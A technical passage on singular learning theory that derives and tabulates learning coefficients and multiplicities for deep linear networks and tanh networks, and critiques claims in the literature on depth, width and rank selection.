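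$$\lambda = \frac{r(M+N-r)}{2}+\frac12\min_s\Big[s(N-r)+(M-r-s)(H-r-s)\Big],$$

with $s$ a whole number from 0 to the smaller of $M-r$ and $H-r$. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, gives the theorem in this form, with inputs and outputs exchanged. The bracket is a parabola in $s$ with its lowest point at $(M+H-N-r)/2$. The four cases of the theorem correspond to where that point falls:

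| Case | Condition | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $N+r\le M+H$, $M+r\le N+H$ and $H+r\le M+N$ | $\tfrac18\big[2(H+r)(M+N)-(M-N)^2-(H+r)^2\big]$, plus $\tfrac18$ if $M+N+H+r$ is odd | 1 if the sum is even, 2 if odd |
| 2 | $M+H<N+r$ | $\tfrac12\big[HM+r(N-H)\big]$ | 1 |
| 3 | $N+H<M+r$ | $\tfrac12\big[HN+r(M-H)\big]$ | 1 |
| 4 | $M+N<H+r$ | $\tfrac12 MN$ | 1 |

In case 1, the best fits divide the spare hidden directions between the two matrices. $A$ reaches some directions that $B$ sends to zero, and $B$ is nonzero on others that $A$ doesn't reach. The rank-1 pairs above are the smallest example. If the lowest point of the parabola is halfway between two whole numbers, two ways of dividing the directions tie, which explains the extra 1/8 and the multiplicity of 2.

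In case 2 there are so many outputs that any condition on $B$ constrains many parameters. At the best fits, the spare part of $A$ is zero and the matching part of $B$ is free. In case 3 there are many inputs instead, so the spare part of $B$ is zero and the matching part of $A$ is free. In case 4 the hidden layer is wide enough for $A$ to preserve every input direction. Small changes in $B$ alone can then produce every small change in the map, so the product has the same coefficient as the single matrix.

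A network with three inputs, five outputs and three hidden units can produce every $5\times3$ matrix. The same map written as a single matrix has $\lambda=7.5$. For the product, *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) lists values of 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 for true ranks 0 to 3. Ranks 0 and 1 fall under case 1, and ranks 2 and 3 under case 2. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) estimates $\lambda$ numerically for a network with three inputs, four outputs, three hidden units and a true rank of 3. Its estimate is 6.329, and the formula gives 6.

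Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives a general bound from the fits in which one matrix is zero and the other is generic. These fits leave out the division of the hidden layer, which is easy to miss. For a $d\times d$ zero map with $H=d\ge 2$, the bound is $d^2/2$, the same as for a single matrix. The exact value is $3d^2/8$ for even $d$ and $(3d^2+1)/8$ for odd $d$, about a quarter lower than the bound.

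### Rank and width for a 4-by-4 map

With four inputs, four outputs and four hidden units, the product can equal any $4\times4$ matrix, but it has 32 parameters instead of the 16 in a single matrix. Case 1 applies at every rank $r$ and gives $\lambda = \tfrac18\big[16(4+r)-(4+r)^2\big]$, plus 1/8 when $r$ is odd.

| True rank $r$ | $\lambda$, one matrix | $\lambda$, two matrices | $m$, two matrices | Evidence ratio at $n=10^6$ |
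| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 1 | $10^{12}$ |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 | $1.4\times10^{7}$ |
| 2 | 8 | 7.5 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the probability of the data under the two-matrix architecture divided by their probability under the single matrix. Up to constant factors, which can easily be large with this many weights, this ratio is $n^{8-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. The expected error for the zero map is $6/n$ with two matrices and $8/n$ with one.

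Writing the map as a product gives low-rank maps a smaller learning coefficient, whereas the coefficient of a single matrix is the same at every rank. Both forms represent the same set of maps, so the change is equivalent to using a different prior over functions, as with the cube in the previous section. The prior probability that the product is within $\delta$ of zero shrinks like $\delta^{2\lambda}=\delta^{12}$, while a ball of radius $\delta$ in the 16-dimensional space of matrices has volume proportional to $\delta^{16}$. Ordinary priors on $A$ and $B$ therefore give a prior on $W$ whose density grows like $\|W\|^{-4}$ as $W$ approaches zero. At rank 3 the density still diverges, but only logarithmically, so $m$ changes and $\lambda$ does not.

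Adding hidden units weakens the preference. The values of $\lambda$ for the same $4\times4$ maps are:

| Hidden units $H$ | $r=0$ | $r=1$ | $r=2$ | $r=3$ | $r=4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Each row is the row above shifted by one place, because in case 1 the formula depends on width and rank only through their sum. At $H=7$ the zero map still has a multiplicity of 2, and from $H=8$ on the preference disappears. At a million data points, the evidence for four hidden units over eight is again $10^{12}$ if the true map is zero and of order 1 if it has rank 4.

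A one-dimensional map shows why. The prior density of the product $b_1a_1$ has a logarithmic peak at zero, so $m=2$. With a second hidden unit the slope is $b_1a_1+b_2a_2$. This sum is near zero only when both terms are small or they cancel, and its density at zero is finite, so $m=1$. A larger map has a sharper peak, and removing it takes more hidden units. Factoring a matrix therefore makes a Bayesian prefer low rank only when the hidden layer is narrow enough, and the cutoff for the zero map is $H=M+N$.

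Going below four hidden units lowers the coefficient of the zero map further, to 5, 3.5 and 2 for $H=3$, 2 and 1. These values reflect both the factorization and the fact that such networks can't produce every $4\times4$ matrix. If the hidden layer is narrower than the true rank, there is no perfect fit and the theorem gives no value. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) reports experiments with six inputs, six outputs, a true rank of 3 and one to six hidden units, so theoretical values exist only for three or more units. The formula gives 13.5, 15, 16 and 17 for three to six units, against 18 for a single matrix. With 500 data points, the expected error is lowest, at 0.027, for three units, the narrowest network that contains the true map, and rises to 0.034 for six.

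### When the true map is only close to low rank

Real maps seldom have exactly low rank. Suppose that a true $4\times4$ map has one large singular value and a second one, $s=0.1$, and that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. The best rank-1 map leaves out the second singular value, which costs $s^2/2=0.005$ per data point. With four hidden units, rank 1 has $\lambda=7$ and rank 2 has $\lambda=7.5$, so the rank-1 fit saves $\tfrac12\log n$ in free energy. Cost and saving balance when

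$$0.005\,n=\tfrac12\log n,$$

which happens near $n=650$. By this reckoning the posterior stays close to the rank-1 map below that sample size and moves to the rank-2 map above it.

This calculation is heuristic because the free energy formula for an imperfect solution assumes a local minimum of the loss, and the rank-1 fit is a saddle point. If a spare hidden unit has incoming and outgoing weights of size $t$ in the missing directions, the product gains a second singular value of $t^2$, and the excess loss falls from $\tfrac12s^2$ to $\tfrac12(s-t^2)^2$. The posterior can therefore move from the rank-1 fit to the rank-2 fit without crossing a barrier.

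The constant terms also matter, because one of them depends on $s$. Ignoring logarithms, the share of the prior within $\delta$ of a rank-1 map is of order $\delta^{14}$. For a map whose second singular value is $s$, the share is $c\,\delta^{15}$ when $\delta$ is small. The two must roughly agree when $\delta$ is about $s$, so $c$ is of order $1/s$. The rank-2 map's prior density is therefore about ten times higher than the calculation assumed, because the map is close to a rank-1 map. This reduces the saving from $\tfrac12\log n$ to $\log(s\sqrt n)$, which is zero at $n=100$, where the rank-1 fit has already lost 0.5 in likelihood. At larger $n$ the saving never exceeds this loss. A better estimate of the changeover is $n\approx 1/s^2=100$, where the sampling error in a singular value is about as large as $s$. The change is gradual, and the figure of 650 overstates how long the preference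 for low rank lasts as $n$ grows.

Comparing two separate networks avoids the saddle point. With one hidden unit, the rank-1 map is a true minimum, because the network cannot produce a map of higher rank, and $\lambda=3.5$. With two hidden units, the rank-2 map has $\lambda=6$. The $\lambda\log n$ term is therefore $2.5\log n$ smaller for the narrow network, which balances its worse fit when $0.005\,n=2.5\log n$, near $n=4{,}200$. Correcting for the small singular value as before lowers this to about 3,000. Here a Bayesian does keep the simpler model for thousands of data points, but most of the difference in $\lambda$ comes from its smaller function class.

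Choosing a width in this way is the rank selection problem that Drton and Plummer study. The usual tool is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes each model by half its dimension times $\log n$. In their example with three inputs and five outputs, the penalty for the three-unit network is $7.5\log n$ whatever the true rank. If the true map is zero, the correct penalty is $4.5\log n-\log\log n$. At $n=1{,}000$ the two penalties are 51.8 and 29.2. Drton and Plummer use this excess to explain why BIC tends to select too small a rank in simulation studies.

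Using the exact $\lambda$ in the penalty is circular, since $\lambda$ depends on the unknown rank. Estimating the map first does not help, because $\lambda$ jumps when the rank changes, and an estimated matrix almost always has the highest rank its model allows. Drton and Plummer average the penalties for all possible true ranks. The weights are the probabilities of the corresponding smaller models. These are also unknown, so Drton and Plummer set up equations that determine all the scores together. The equations can be solved one model at a time, starting with the smallest, and each score is the positive solution of a quadratic equation. The resulting penalty never exceeds that of BIC, and it approaches the correct one as $n$ grows.

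### Hidden units with labelled meanings

The low-rank preference depends on the freedom to arrange the hidden layer in many ways. Hayashi and Sawada study what happens when the data remove that freedom. In a concept bottleneck model, each hidden unit is also trained to match a labelled concept, such as a clinical finding in an X-ray image, from which the last layer then predicts a grade for arthritis. In the linear version the model predicts the concepts as $c=Ax$ and the outputs as $y=BAx$. The loss gap behaves like

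$$\|BA-B_0A_0\|^2+\|A-A_0\|^2,$$

where $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the true matrices. The second term fixes $A$. Hayashi and Sawada conclude that $B$ is then fixed too, so that the model is regular, with $\lambda=(M+N)H/2$ and $m=1$.

That conclusion holds only if $A_0$ has rank $H$, meaning that no concept is a linear combination of the others. The theorem omits this condition, but without it $BA_0$ does not determine $B$. If $A_0$ has a lower rank $\rho$, some directions in $B$ have no effect, and the same loss gap gives $\lambda=(HM+N\rho)/2$. The published value therefore cannot hold when there are more concepts than inputs. This affects the paper's comparison plots, which fix the number of inputs at one and let the number of concepts grow.

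For a $4\times4$ map with four independent concepts, $\lambda$ is 16 at every rank of $BA$. This value also covers the error in predicting the concepts, so it should be compared with the value for a single $8\times4$ matrix that predicts outputs and concepts together, rather than with the earlier 6 to 8. That matrix also has $\lambda=16$, so factoring no longer lowers $\lambda$ when the concepts are labelled.

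Hayashi and Sawada also consider a network in which the concepts are extra outputs and the hidden units are unlabelled. The 2005 theorem then applies with $N+4$ outputs in place of $N$. Here it also gives 16, because the four independent concepts already give the combined map rank 4, the highest possible with four inputs.

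## The same linear map with three or more layers

A linear map can also be factored into more than two matrices. A deep linear network with $L$ matrices, or depth $L$, computes $y = W_L\cdots W_2W_1x$. It can still produce every linear map if its hidden layers are wide enough. Adding the second matrix lowered $\lambda$ for maps of low rank, and adding more can lower it further, but only up to a point.

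### The formula for any depth

In 2024 Aoyagi extended the two-matrix theorem to any number of matrices. The formula depends on the rank $r$ of the true map and the $L+1$ widths of the network, which are the number of inputs $M$, the size of each hidden layer and the number of outputs $N$.

1. Subtract $r$ from every width. The results are the reduced widths.
2. Select the narrow layers. Start with the two smallest reduced widths. Divide the sum of the selected values by one less than their number. If the next smallest reduced width is no larger than this quotient, add it to the selection and repeat. Otherwise stop.
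3. Let $\ell+1$ be the number of selected layers, $\Delta_j$ their reduced widths and $S$ the sum of these. Let $a$ be the remainder when $S$ is divided by $\ell$, or $\ell$ itself if the division is exact. Then

$$\lambda = \frac{r(M+N-r)}{2} + \frac14\left[\frac{S^2}{\ell} - \sum_j \Delta_j^2 + \frac{a(\ell-a)}{\ell}\right],\qquad m = a(\ell-a)+1 .$$

A network with six inputs, hidden layers of 5 and 12 units, five outputs and a true map of rank 1 has reduced widths 5, 4, 11 and 4. The two smallest add up to 8, which is more than 5, so the 5 is included with them. The sum is now 13, and half of that is 6.5, which is less than 11, so the 11 is left out. With $\ell=2$, $S=13$ and $a=1$, the formula gives $\lambda = 5+\tfrac14(84.5-57+0.5) = 12$ and $m=2$. A single $5\times6$ matrix has $\lambda=15$. The layer of 12 units doesn't change $\lambda$, since the two-matrix formula for the network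 without it also gives 12.

Aoyagi also analyzes networks with a bias vector in every layer. The biases affect the output only through one combined constant vector, so together they add $N/2$ to $\lambda$ regardless of the number of layers.

### Half a codimension

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi give a much shorter statement of the same result, that $\lambda$ is half the codimension of the set of matrix tuples whose product is the true map. For example, four $4\times4$ matrices have 64 weights, and the tuples with product zero form a set of dimension 54, so the codimension is 10 and $\lambda=5$.

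As with two matrices, counting conditions on the weights gives the codimension. Suppose all widths equal $d$ and the true map is zero. The first matrix receives a $d$-dimensional input, and each matrix may remove some of the dimensions that reach it. Let $e_i$ be the number that matrix $i$ removes. The product is zero when the $e_i$ add up to $d$.

A $d\times d$ matrix whose kernel (the set of inputs it sends to zero) has dimension $e_i$ satisfies $e_i^2$ conditions. The kernel should also lie inside the part of the layer that the earlier matrices still reach, because a kernel direction outside that part removes nothing. The earlier matrices have already removed $e_1+\dots+e_{i-1}$ dimensions, so each of the $e_i$ kernel directions has to satisfy that many further conditions. Altogether this makes

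$$\sum_i e_i^2+\sum_{j<i}e_ie_j = \tfrac12\Big(d^2+\sum_i e_i^2\Big)$$

conditions. At a typical tuple of this kind, $K$ rises quadratically in every direction that leads out of the set, so the local coefficient is half this number. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove that no other kind of tuple satisfies fewer conditions. Hence

$$\lambda = \tfrac14\Big(d^2+\min\sum_i e_i^2\Big).$$

(That no special point has a still lower coefficient follows from Aoyagi's theorem. The proof that $\lambda$ is half the codimension consists of comparing the two formulas.)

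The sum of squares is smallest when the removed dimensions are split as evenly as possible among the matrices. For $d=4$, a single matrix has to remove all four dimensions, so $\lambda=(16+16)/4=8$. Two matrices can remove two each, which gives 6. Three can remove 2, 1 and 1, which gives 5.5, and four can remove one each, which gives 5. Adding a fifth matrix leaves $\lambda$ at 5 because there are only four dimensions to remove.

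If the true map has rank $r$, the network has to carry $r$ dimensions through and remove only $d-r$. The formula then applies with $d-r$ in place of $d$, plus the term $r(2d-r)/2$ for the part that it carries. Here are the values of $\lambda$ for the $4\times4$ map with four units in every hidden layer, with $m$ in brackets:

| Depth $L$ | Half the number of weights | $r=0$ | $r=1$ | $r=2$ | $r=3$ | $r=4$ |
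| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 8 (1) | 8 (1) | 8 (1) | 8 (1) | 8 (1) |
| 2 | 16 | 6 (1) | 7 (2) | 7.5 (1) | 8 (2) | 8 (1) |
| 3 | 24 | 5.5 (3) | 6.5 (1) | 7.5 (3) | 8 (3) | 8 (1) |
| 4 | 32 | 5 (1) | 6.5 (4) | 7.5 (5) | 8 (4) | 8 (1) |
| 5 | 40 | 5 (5) | 6.5 (7) | 7.5 (7) | 8 (5) | 8 (1) |

Each new matrix adds 16 weights, but $\lambda$ never increases. For the zero map, a Bayesian learner's expected error falls from $8/n$ with one matrix to $5/n$ with four.

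These are global values, and other perfect fits of the same network can have larger local ones. If the first of four matrices is zero and the others are invertible, the network computes the zero map with a local coefficient of 8 instead of 5. This is a large difference, whereas Lau and colleagues, who use deep linear networks as test cases for estimators, do not expect local values to differ much between perfect fits, though they say they do not know this for certain.

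### How much evidence the extra layers bring

At a million data points, the four-layer network gives data from the zero map a probability $n^3=10^{18}$ times higher than the single matrix does, and $n=10^6$ times higher than the two-layer network does, up to constant factors. Its advantage over the three-layer network is only $\sqrt n/(\log n)^2$, or about 5. The difference of 1/2 in $\lambda$ alone would give a factor of $\sqrt n=1000$, but the three-layer network's larger multiplicity offsets most of it.

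The constant factors matter more in deep networks than in shallow ones. Doubling the range of the prior on every weight makes a product of $L$ matrices $2^L$ times larger, and the share of the prior near the zero map shrinks by a factor of $2^{2\lambda L}$. This factor is $2^{24}$ for two layers and $2^{40}$ for four, so the four-layer network loses a factor of $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, from its million-fold advantage over the two-layer one. The leading term of the expected error, $\lambda/n$, does not depend on the range of the prior, so the comparison of errors is more reliable than the comparison of evidence.

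### Where the effect stops

For a $d\times d$ map of rank $r$ with all widths $d$, adding layers stops lowering $\lambda$ once the depth reaches $d-r$, the number of dimensions the map removes. For the zero map, $\lambda$ stays at $d(d+1)/4$ from depth $d$ onwards. The rank-2 column of the table stops falling after two layers for the same reason.

The multiplicity keeps growing, however. For $r<d$ and $L\ge d-r$ it is $(d-r)(L-d+r)+1$, so each layer after the fourth raises the evidence for the $4\times4$ zero map by another factor of order $(\log n)^4$, before constants. The extra multiplicity reflects the freedom to choose which matrices stay idle, though it does not simply count the choices. With six layers there are 15 ways to pick the four matrices that each remove a dimension, and $m$ is 9. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi know of no simple relation between the two numbers. (Their printed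 formula for $m$ lacks the final $+1$, without which a single matrix would have multiplicity zero.)

**Rank.** When all widths are $d$ and the map has full rank, every matrix in a perfect fit is invertible, so $\lambda=d^2/2$ and $m=1$ at every depth, as for a single matrix. At rank $d-1$, the map sends one dimension to zero, and depth changes the multiplicity $m$ but not $\lambda$, as it did for the product of single weights at slope 0.

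Depth also makes no difference if some layer has exactly $r$ units. In that case $\lambda=r(M+N-r)/2$, half the dimension of the set of rank-$r$ matrices. For example, a rank-1 $4\times4$ map has $\lambda=3.5$ in any linear network with a one-unit hidden layer.

**Width.** Removing a dimension at a wide layer takes more conditions than removing it at a narrow one. To see how many more, sort all the reduced widths of the network from smallest to largest, $\Delta_0\le\Delta_1\le\dots\le\Delta_L$. The theorem of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, slightly rearranged, gives the codimension as

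$$r(M+N-r)+\min_e\Big[\tfrac12\Big(\Delta_0^2+\sum_{i=1}^L e_i^2\Big)+\sum_{i=1}^L e_i(\Delta_i-\Delta_0)\Big],$$

where the $e_i$ are non-negative whole numbers that add up to $\Delta_0$. For the $4\times4$ zero map, moving one of the four removals to a hidden layer lowers the first part of the bracket by 3, from 16 to 13. If the layer has $H$ units, the move adds $H-4$ to the second part. It pays off with six units, breaks even with seven and costs too much with eight.

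So depth has no effect when every hidden layer has at least eight units. In general, the cutoff for the zero map is $M+N$ units, the same as for two matrices. Here too, adding one unit to every hidden layer changes $\lambda$ and $m$ in the same way as raising the true rank by one. The five columns of the table therefore also give the values for the zero map with 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 units in each hidden layer.

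One narrow layer is enough to keep some of the effect. With hidden layers of 100, 4 and 100 units, the zero map has $\lambda=6$, the same as for two matrices with four hidden units, because the two wide layers do not enter the formula.

For the zero map, reordering the layer widths, including those of the input and output, does not change $\lambda$ or $m$. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and three outputs has 10 weights, and one with two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs has 12, but both have $\lambda=2$. With a single matrix in place of the two layers, $\lambda$ would be 3 for the first network and 2 for the second, so factoring lowers the coefficient only for the first.

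Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call this invariance surprising because the sets of perfect fits look quite different. The first network's set has three pieces, two of codimension 4 and one of codimension 6, while the second's has two pieces, both of codimension 4. Their proof uses equivariant cohomology, a tool from topology, and they have no elementary proof. If the true map is not zero, the term $r(M+N-r)$ depends on the input and output widths, so only the hidden layers can be reordered freely. For example, a $4\times4$ map has the same coefficient at every rank whether its hidden layers have 4, 6 and 6 units (100 weights) or 6, 4 and 6 units (96 weights).

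### Does this help explain why deep networks work?

Aoyagi calls the fall of $\lambda$ with depth "one of the theoretical reasons" for the effectiveness of deep linear networks. The argument rests on the $\lambda\log n$ term of the free energy. If more layers mean a smaller $\lambda$, deeper models come closer to the true distribution of the data even though they have more weights.

Lau and colleagues plotted the exact $\lambda$ of random linear networks with 2 to 800 layers and found that it falls as depth grows. This seems to support the same conclusion, but the plot doesn't isolate the effect of depth. They also drew the widths at random, between 100 and 2,000, and then the rank of the true map, between zero and the smallest width. The smallest width averages about 575 in a two-layer network, which has three widths, and is typically around 102 in an 800-layer network. The deeper networks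 in the plot therefore have a tighter bottleneck and a true map of lower rank, and either of these would lower $\lambda$ even at a fixed depth.

The effect is smaller when the function and the widths are held fixed. For the $100\times100$ zero map with 100 units in every hidden layer, $\lambda$ is 5,000 for one matrix, 3,750 for two, 2,750 for ten and 2,525 for a hundred or more. Adding the second matrix accounts for about half of the total fall. Going from ten matrices to a hundred lowers $\lambda$ by a further 8% and adds 900,000 weights.

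Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi take the equal-width formula to show that the codimension is "not too sensitive" to depth and depends on width instead. That is a fair description of the numbers, but in their example the width is also the number of inputs and outputs. Doubling it quadruples the number of entries in the map's matrix, and the coefficient of a single matrix quadruples too. A better test of width keeps the map fixed and changes only the hidden layers. In the ten-layer network above, widening them from 100 to 200 units raises $\lambda$ from 2,750 to 5,000, which cancels the entire reduction due to depth.

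They also call deep linear networks "mildly singular", because $\lambda$ equals half the codimension of the set of perfect fits, the largest value that the general bound allows. The cube of a single weight is more singular, with $\lambda=1/6$ at slope 0 against a bound of 1/2. Deep linear networks have no such extra flatness at a typical perfect fit, so depth lowers $\lambda$ only by enlarging the set of perfect fits. For the $4\times4$ zero map, this set has dimension 0, 20, 37, 54 and 70 at depths 1 to 5. Each new matrix adds 16 weights, and the set grows by 20, 17, 17 and then 16 dimensions, so $\lambda$ falls each time by half the excess over 16.

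None of this contradicts Aoyagi's formula, and part of the argument still holds. Counting weights would give the four-layer $4\times4$ network a penalty of $32\log n$, but the correct leading penalty is between $5\log n$ and $8\log n$. The claim that extra layers add almost nothing to a Bayesian learner's penalty, whatever the true map, is therefore better supported than the claim that they help. They help only if the true map has low rank and the hidden layers are not too wide. Even then, the extra layers, like the second matrix, only change the prior over maps. Around zero, the prior density over $4\times4$ matrices grows roughly like $\|W\|^{-6}$ with four layers, compared with $\|W\|^{-4}$ with two.

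Aoyagi also connects the coefficients with double descent, the observation that test error can fall again as a model grows past the size where one would expect it to overfit. The formula gives an error that falls as a network gets deeper. But when the map is fixed and the hidden layers get wider, $\lambda$ rises and then levels off, so the Bayesian error has no second descent as width increases.

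Networks in use often have hidden layers too wide for the effect to occur. Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network on images of handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,024 units and ten outputs. A linear network of the same shape, given linearly independent inputs, would have $\lambda=784\cdot10/2=3{,}920$ for every true map. That is far less than half its number of weights, a half that comes to about 931,000. A single $10\times784$ matrix has the same coefficient, and adding more layers of 1,024 units would not change it.

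## The zero function in a network with one tanh hidden layer

A linear network becomes an ordinary neural network when each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function, its activation function, to the input it receives. Take one input, one output and $H$ hidden units whose activation is tanh, an S-shaped curve through the origin:

$$f(x,w)=\sum_{h=1}^H a_h\tanh(b_h x).$$

Each unit has an input weight $b_h$ and an output weight $a_h$, so the network has $2H$ weights. Suppose the true function is zero, so the outputs in the data are pure noise. The network could represent this function without any hidden units, and $\lambda$ measures how much having them increases a Bayesian learner's prediction error.

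Aoyagi and Watanabe found the exact value in 2005. As Watanabe (2026) restates it in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*,

$$\lambda=\frac{H+k^2+k}{4k+2},$$

where $k$ is the whole part of $\sqrt H$. The multiplicity, which Aoyagi (2019) gives in *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection*, is 2 when $H$ is a perfect square and 1 otherwise.

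| Hidden units $H$ | Half the number of weights | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 3/2 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 2 |

When $H$ is a perfect square, the formula reduces to $\sqrt H/2$, so quadrupling the width doubles $\lambda$. Between perfect squares, $\lambda$ increases linearly with $H$. At 100 units, one more unit adds two weights but raises $\lambda$ by only 1/42, whereas two more weights in a regular model would raise it by 1.

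With a single unit, $K$ behaves like $a^2b^2$, the loss gap of the two-factor slope. In a linear network with one input and one output, $\lambda$ stays at 1/2 however many hidden units there are, because the output is always a straight line. A tanh network can produce more functions near zero as it gets wider, so its $\lambda$ keeps rising.

### Where the square root comes from

The Taylor series of tanh has only odd powers, $\tanh(bx)=bx-\tfrac13b^3x^3+\tfrac2{15}b^5x^5-\dots$, so up to constant factors the coefficients of $x, x^3, x^5,\dots$ in the network's output are

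$$g_s=\sum_h a_h b_h^{2s-1},\qquad s=1,2,3,\dots$$

We can replace $K$ with the sum of the squares of the $g_s$, and only the first $H$ of these matter. The numbers $b_1^2,\dots,b_H^2$ are the roots of a polynomial of degree $H$, so the $H$th and higher powers of each $b_h^2$ are combinations of its lower powers, with the same coefficients for every unit. Every later $g_s$ is therefore a combination of the first $H$.

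The learner can make the $g_s$ small by shrinking the output weights, the input weights, or both. To find the best mixture, suppose that all the input weights have size at most $t$, which has a prior share of order $t^H$. Then $g_s$ is $t^{2s-1}$ times a linear combination of the output weights, and for typical input weights these combinations are independent of one another. Keeping $g_s$ below $\delta$ means keeping its combination below $\delta/t^{2s-1}$. That is a restriction only if $t^{2s-1}$ is larger than $\delta$. With $t=\delta^\tau$, the share of the prior that fits to within $\delta$ is of order $\delta^{E(\tau)}$, where

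$$E(\tau)=H\tau+\sum_{s=1}^{H}\max\big(0,\;1-(2s-1)\tau\big).$$

The largest share belongs to the smallest exponent, and $\lambda$ is half of that exponent. While $j$ terms of the sum are positive, raising $\tau$ increases the first part of $E$ at rate $H$ and lowers the sum at rate $1+3+\dots+(2j-1)=j^2$. So $E$ falls while $j^2>H$ and rises once $j^2<H$. It reaches its minimum at $\tau=1/(2k+1)$, with the value

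$$E=k+\frac{H-k^2}{2k+1},$$

and half of this is the exact formula. If $H$ is a perfect square, $E$ is flat between $\tau=1/(2k+1)$ and $\tau=1/(2k-1)$. A whole range of sizes $t$ then contributes equally, which supplies the extra logarithm and makes $m=2$.

This argument applies only near the origin, where all the weights are zero, but the network can also compute the zero function at other weight settings. A theorem in Aoyagi's 2019 paper covers these. If scaling a group of weights by a common factor multiplies each of the functions by some power of that factor, then setting the whole group to zero never raises the local coefficient. The $g_s$ have this property both in the input weights and in the output weights, so no setting has a smaller local coefficient than the origin.

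The other parameter settings that give the zero function can have much larger local coefficients. *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2010) gives a formula that covers all of these settings for networks with one input. In a network of 100 units whose output weights are all zero, the local coefficient is about 7.3 if the input weights share one nonzero value, and 50 if they are nonzero and all differ in absolute value.

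*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that a local coefficient is at least half the rank of the Hessian of the loss. With 100 different input weights the Hessian has rank 100, so the coefficient is at least 50. It is also at most 50 by the codimension bound, so it is exactly 50. At the origin all the second derivatives vanish, and the inequality gives only $\lambda\ge0$.

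### Prices and a budget

Kurumadani extends the calculation to other activation functions and gives an upper bound on $2\lambda$ at the origin. For one input and one output, we add up the orders of the nonzero terms in the Taylor series of the activation at zero, lowest first, until the total reaches the number of input weights. The bound is the number of terms added, or the number of output weights if that is smaller. If only part of the last term's order is needed to reach the total, the term counts as that fraction.

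For tanh the prices are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the first $k$ items cost $k^2$. A budget of $H$ buys $k$ whole items and a fraction $(H-k^2)/(2k+1)$ of the next, which is the minimum of $E$ again. (The two calculations are the two sides of one linear programme, and $\tau$ is the number of items that one more unit of budget would buy.)

For 100 hidden units the rule gives:

| Activation | Prices | Bought with a budget of 100 | $\lambda$ for the zero function | Status |
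| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x$ (identity) | 1 | 1 item, 99 left over | 0.5 | exact |
| tanh | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 10 items | 5 | exact |
| swish | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | 10 items for 91, and 9/20 of the next | at most 5.225 | upper bound |
| $e^x-1$ | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 13 items for 91, and 9/14 of the next | 6.82 | exact |

Swish is the function $x/(1+e^{-x})$, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The rule does not apply to the ReLU, which has a corner at zero and so no Taylor series there. The rule gives an upper bound on the local coefficient at the origin, which is also an upper bound on the global $\lambda$. Kurumadani notes that, for one input and evenly spaced exponents in the Taylor series, this bound equals the exact local value that Aoyagi had found. This covers tanh and $e^x-1$, and by Aoyagi's theorem on scaling, their local values are also the global ones. The exponents for swish are not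 evenly spaced, so its value is only an upper bound. The value for the identity comes from the formula for two matrices.

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ depends on which Taylor terms of the activation are nonzero, not on their size. Sine and arctangent have the same nonzero terms as tanh and therefore the same $\lambda$, although their curves look quite different away from zero. The activation $e^x-1$ has even terms as well as odd ones, which raises its $\lambda$ for the same reason that $b+wx$ had a higher one than $wx$. Tanh units without biases can produce only odd functions, whereas exponential units can also produce even ones, so the four coefficients reflect different function classes as well as different rules.

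With a pure power $x^r$ as activation, each hidden unit adds $1/(2r)$ to the learning coefficient of the zero function, up to a maximum of $1/2$. One unit gives $\lambda=1/(2r)$, the value found earlier for the network $b\,a^rx^r$ at zero, and $r$ or more units give $\lambda=1/2$. The network represents the same functions in both cases, the multiples of $x^r$ (if $r$ is even, the output weight supplies the sign). Adding units therefore removes the advantage that the power gave to the zero function.

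With $M$ inputs and $N$ outputs, the rule counts Taylor coefficients of the network's output, lowest degree first, until their degrees add up to $MH$ or the count reaches $NH$. The bound on $\lambda$ is half the count. At degree $p$ there are $N$ coefficients for each distinct product of $p$ inputs, including products that repeat an input, such as $x_1^2x_2$. With more than one input and output, the rule can overstate $\lambda$ even for tanh. For two inputs, two outputs and two hidden units, $MH$ is 4 and there are four coefficients of degree 1, so the rule gives $\lambda\le2$. Aoyagi's exact value from 2019 is $5/3$.

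The rule misses fits in which the outputs of the two units cancel, as it does for the product of two $2\times2$ matrices, which has $\lambda=3/2$ at the zero map. In the tanh network, the linear terms can cancel but the cubic terms generally do not, so the input weights must also shrink to order $\delta^{1/3}$, which adds 1/6 to $\lambda$.

### A true function that needs one unit

Now let the true function be $\tanh(x)$, with one input and one output. In a network with a single unit, both weights must have the correct values, so $\lambda=1$. In a wider network, there are two main ways for an extra unit to leave the function unchanged. Both of its weights can be zero, or it can duplicate the true unit by having the same input weight, as long as the output weights of all the copies add up to 1.

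In the network with two units, if the extra unit outputs zero, its contribution to $K$ behaves like $a^2b^2$. This adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, and the true unit adds 1, for a total of 3/2.

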